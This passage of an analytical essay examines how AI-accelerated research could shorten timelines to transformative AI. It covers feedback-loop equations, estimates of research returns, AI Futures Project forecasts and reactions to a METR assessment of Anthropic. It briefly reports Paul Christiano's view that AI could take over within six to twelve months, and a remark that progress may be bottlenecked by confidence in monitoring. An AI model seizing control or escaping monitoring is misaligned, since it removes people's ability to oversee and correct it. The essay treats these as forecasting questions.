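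Legislators can also demand documents. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests that members ask for the full METR report. Members could read the redacted evidence in private, which would protect trade secrets while letting someone besides METR and Anthropic judge it. But a subpoena can only produce records that exist, so investigators can't reconstruct a laboratory's research speed if it hasn't saved its old training methods or tracked how it used its compute.

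## How far faster research brings transformative AI closer

Faster research brings transformative AI closer, but how much closer depends on whether the speedup lasts and whether it keeps growing. Suppose transformative AI is ten years away at the old pace. If a laboratory makes an extra year of progress in one jump and then returns to the old pace, the wait falls to nine years. If the pace doubles and stays doubled, the wait falls to five.

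The wait is much shorter if the pace starts at twice the old one and then doubles again every year. After t years the pace is 2 × 2^t, and the total progress by year T is:

progress = 2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

This equals ten when 2^T is about 4.47, so T is about 2.2 years. The first year brings 2.9 years' worth of progress, the second brings 5.8, and the rest takes about two months.

The starting figure of ten is an assumption, and people disagree widely about the true figure. Nobody knows what score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would correspond to transformative AI. The table shows the wait in years for three different distances.

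| Progress remaining, in years at the old pace | After a one-year jump | At a doubled pace | At a doubled pace that doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 29 | 15 | 3.5 |

Suppose one person puts the distance to transformative AI at 5 years and another puts it at 30. Their estimates of the wait differ by 25 years if there is only a single jump, but by two years if the pace keeps doubling. For anyone who expects continued doubling, the distance matters less than whether the doubling can continue.

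METR's estimate for Anthropic corresponds to a doubled pace. METR fitted one straight line to the scores since October 2025, so its chart doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. Forecasts that it will rise further are based mainly on a theory about how advances in research speed up later research.

### When each improvement pays for the next

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of ideas:

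dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β is above zero and represents ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

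Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as A rises. Human laboratories have avoided this by hiring. But if AI does all the research, better technology also supplies more labour. Let A stand for efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of compute. Total labour is then compute times efficiency, or L = C × A, and the growth rate becomes:

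growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With compute fixed, growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort.

For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, the extra labour multiplies research by 2^0.6, or 1.52, while the next ideas become 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard to find. The growth rate rises by 7%, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β were 0.75, r would be 0.8, and each doubling would take 11% longer than the one before.

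Even with r below 1, automating research could bring a lot of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. Adding that many to a staff of thousands would cause a burst of fast progress that gradually faded. Davidson likewise expects automation to make progress much faster, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating.

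The condition r > 1 assumes that research needs only labour. If it also needs experiments, and labour has the exponent of 0.55 that Greenblatt uses, doubling labour at fixed compute counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of research effort. The loop then sustains itself only if 0.55 × r is above 1, so r must be above about 1.8. If, as Davidson argues, better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, this threshold would fall back towards 1.

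Ord's own objection is that the equation treats feedback as continuous, but a laboratory has to design, train and start using a model before that model can help with the next. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 7% less, infinitely many doublings fit into about seven years, which is impossible in practice. Ord shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed to develop and start using each new model shrinks towards zero.

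Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up to a very high but steady rate, set by the shortest possible loop, and later level off as the remaining improvements run out. A minimum loop length also makes the 2.2-year wait harder to achieve. If each generation of models took at least three months, there would be time for at most eight complete generations in 2.2 years, and each would have to bring more than a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Laboratories can shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though he expects the quickest kinds of improvement to run out first if nothing else changes.

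### Estimates for software

When a field grows steadily, r equals the growth rate of its technology divided by the growth rate of its research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI models have become about 2.5 times as efficient at a fixed task, while research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an r of 1.07. The table compares this with earlier estimates he collected.

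| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, separate estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so they are compatible with both accelerating and fading progress. Tadepalli's figure may also be too high, because he counts only staff as research effort. Laboratories were buying more chips for experiments over the same years, and those chips probably produced some of the efficiency gain he credits to people.

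If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Full automation may never come, so Tadepalli adds a requirement for partial automation. AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't hold up everything else. He estimates how quickly this will happen from METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. That is more than three times as fast as the loop requires, though the estimate is again uncertain enough that the true rate could be too slow. The estimate also assumes that a model can do any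 research task shorter than its horizon, which is doubtful for tasks that depend on judgement.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both requirements held in 49% of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more informative about which input matters most. Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Anthropic redacted its figures for that rate from METR's report.

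*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* also gave roughly even odds that progress would accelerate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* called the evidence inconclusive but acceleration plausible enough to prepare for. These judgements agree partly because they rely on the same few studies, most of them about fields other than today's language models.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts in 2026

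The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. At the time, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compared the scenario to an 80th-percentile outcome for speed and reported that the median forecast of co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, had already moved later, from 2027 to 2028.

The group now publishes regular forecasts from a mathematical model. It takes in the growth of compute and research staff, how far AI has automated coding, and how good AI is at "research taste", meaning the skill of choosing experiments and interpreting them. The model calculates how much these speed up research and feeds the result back into the next generation's abilities. The forecasts concern three milestones:

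- An automated coder is an AI for which a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- With a superhuman AI researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the time horizons METR measures had been growing faster than the two forecasters had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone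 brings the date forward by about six months, so a good part of his shift came from a new opinion about the target rather than faster measured progress.

By August the group had become less willing to rely on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two inputs, company revenue and their favourite, the speedup AI gives to coding. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2, assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder at a speedup of 20. The part above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. The group's forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before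 2029.

The November update moved much further. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had accelerated and how much of that was due to AI, and concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Calculating AI's share additively or logarithmically gives similar answers here, so the figure depends mainly on METR's two estimates, both of which METR considered uncertain.

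A factor of 1.7 was far above what the group had expected. According to the Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), the group's reconstruction of *AI 2027* doesn't reach that factor until about April 2027, so reality would be five months ahead of the scenario. In August, Lifland and colleagues had estimated that reality was moving at only 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

The November update used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive:

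| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with an AI speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of AI's speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how far Anthropic has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

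All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The February date deserves the least weight, because the method behind it treats the factor of 1.7 as known. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely when the speedup is at least 1.7 as when it is smaller, the report should raise a 4% chance to only about 30%. The group may have good reason to trust METR over its old model. But a model whose forecast was just badly wrong is a weak guide to the next few months, and the group couldn't establish why it was wrong. When the group also required the runs to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the predicted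 date moved later.

The other methods don't require 1.7 to be exactly right, and most of them still give 2027. Some also leave out any further speedup from automation, which would make their dates too late. But the methods are not fully independent, since most draw on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's models overestimate their own share of the work, or its benchmarks overstate broader ability, several of the dates will be too early at once.

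### Who else moved

Cotra observed that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project got a similar result, but it used the same data, so Todd's projection adds little independent support.

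Mowshowitz (2026) describes other reactions to METR's assessment in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress, said AI could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that people use "timelines" for several events, including the arrival of an AI with certain abilities, visible effects on the physical world, and the moment when people can no longer change the outcome. Christiano and Patel may therefore disagree less than their dates suggest.

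Davidson is less bullish than the AI Futures Project and thinks the feedback loop could still turn out either way. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, moved in the opposite direction from most. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first but became less comfortable with that position over the next two weeks.

### Why the wait could still be long

It often takes months to learn whether an important research decision was right. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt immediately, and Ord thinks that performance may plateau where no such score exists. Models have designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a model could do METR's kinds of task with perfect reliability. The model might still learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity.

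The usual reply is that AI research offers unusually fast feedback, since an agent can change some code, train a small model and see whether it improved. Models may also learn to predict such results. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a study in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would work. Preliminary tests that the AI Futures Project discussed in August found Claude Opus 5 level with experts in research taste, though only on verifiable tasks. These results are good evidence that models can learn judgement where feedback is quick, but much weaker evidence that they can choose a research direction that will take a year to show results. People may therefore keep that job for longer than the extrapolations of research taste imply.

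Data could also run short. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to the same review, and people may struggle to produce useful examples for models that outperform them. In mathematics and coding, laboratories have got around this by letting models generate attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. That works for much of AI research too, but in biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

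Tadepalli's point that extra chips for experiments may explain part of Anthropic's acceleration also weakens the case that transformative AI will arrive soon. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling the usual growth of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. He also finds it hard to believe that AI makes researchers about seven times as fast, which an overall AI speedup of about 1.6 would require. If it did, he calculates, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best models. The sacrifices that OpenAI's researchers said they would accept imply that AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast, for an overall speedup of 1.10 to 1.12.

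The comparison with OpenAI is weaker evidence against a large uplift than it looks. Its survey asked what researchers would give up to use the best models instead of GPT-5.2, already a capable coding model, so the answers leave out the gains from GPT-5.2 and earlier tools. Tadepalli accepts that the true uplift is above 1.3, though not far above it. His figures are still a good reason to doubt a sevenfold uplift, and therefore the earliest forecasts.

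Davidson considers it plausible that compute will eventually cap the pace of progress at several times today's. Such a cap would lengthen a short wait for transformative AI only a little. Suppose the pace starts at twice the old one, doubles within a year and then stays at four times the old pace. Ten years' worth of progress at the old pace would then take 2.8 years, compared with 2.2 if the pace kept doubling every year. Thirty years' worth would take 7.8 years instead of 3.5. People who think transformative AI is far off should therefore care much more about the cap than people who think it is close.

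Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have closed much of the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. If better internal models were now the key to fast research, a company with weaker ones should have fallen further behind. He concedes that a gap may remain between the companies' unreleased models. Companies that are behind can also copy the leader's innovations, so this evidence counts more against one company pulling far ahead than against AI speeding up the whole field.

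An automated AI researcher wouldn't necessarily be good at everything else. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a top-expert-dominating AI as another research milestone, which faster research reaches sooner. Tadepalli objects that this is the step people with long timelines dispute, because they expect a lack of data from other fields to slow progress, and that METR's assessment has no bearing on it. Mowshowitz answers that a company could use its automated researchers to build the broader AI. That would help if progress requires a better way to learn from scarce data, but less so if people have to spend months collecting the data in hospitals or factories.

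Developers may also choose to go more slowly. Kahn reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to "increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring" and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial slowdown, so a pause would make them wrong without showing that the group had misjudged the technology.

To count as transformative in Karnofsky's sense, AI has to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that even AI that surpasses people at everything may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, factories need specialised materials and new products have to comply with regulation. An AI could design a vaccine quickly, for example, but somebody would still have to manufacture it and give it to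 each patient.

Suppose transformative AI is ten years away at the current pace, with six of those years spent on AI progress and four on building, testing and adopting things at the usual speed. Doubling the pace of AI progress then cuts the wait to seven years, compared with five if all ten years were AI progress. If the pace starts doubled and doubles every year, the AI part takes 1.6 years and the whole wait is 5.6 years, compared with 2.2 if it were all AI progress.

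The four years needn't be fixed, though. Companies can build factories and change their working methods while models are still improving, and more capable AI could shorten the tests or help regulators work faster. According to the review, an intelligence explosion could bring some medical cures forward by years or decades. Work done only on computers has fewer of these delays, so AI could transform software and cybersecurity well before it transforms medicine or manufacturing.
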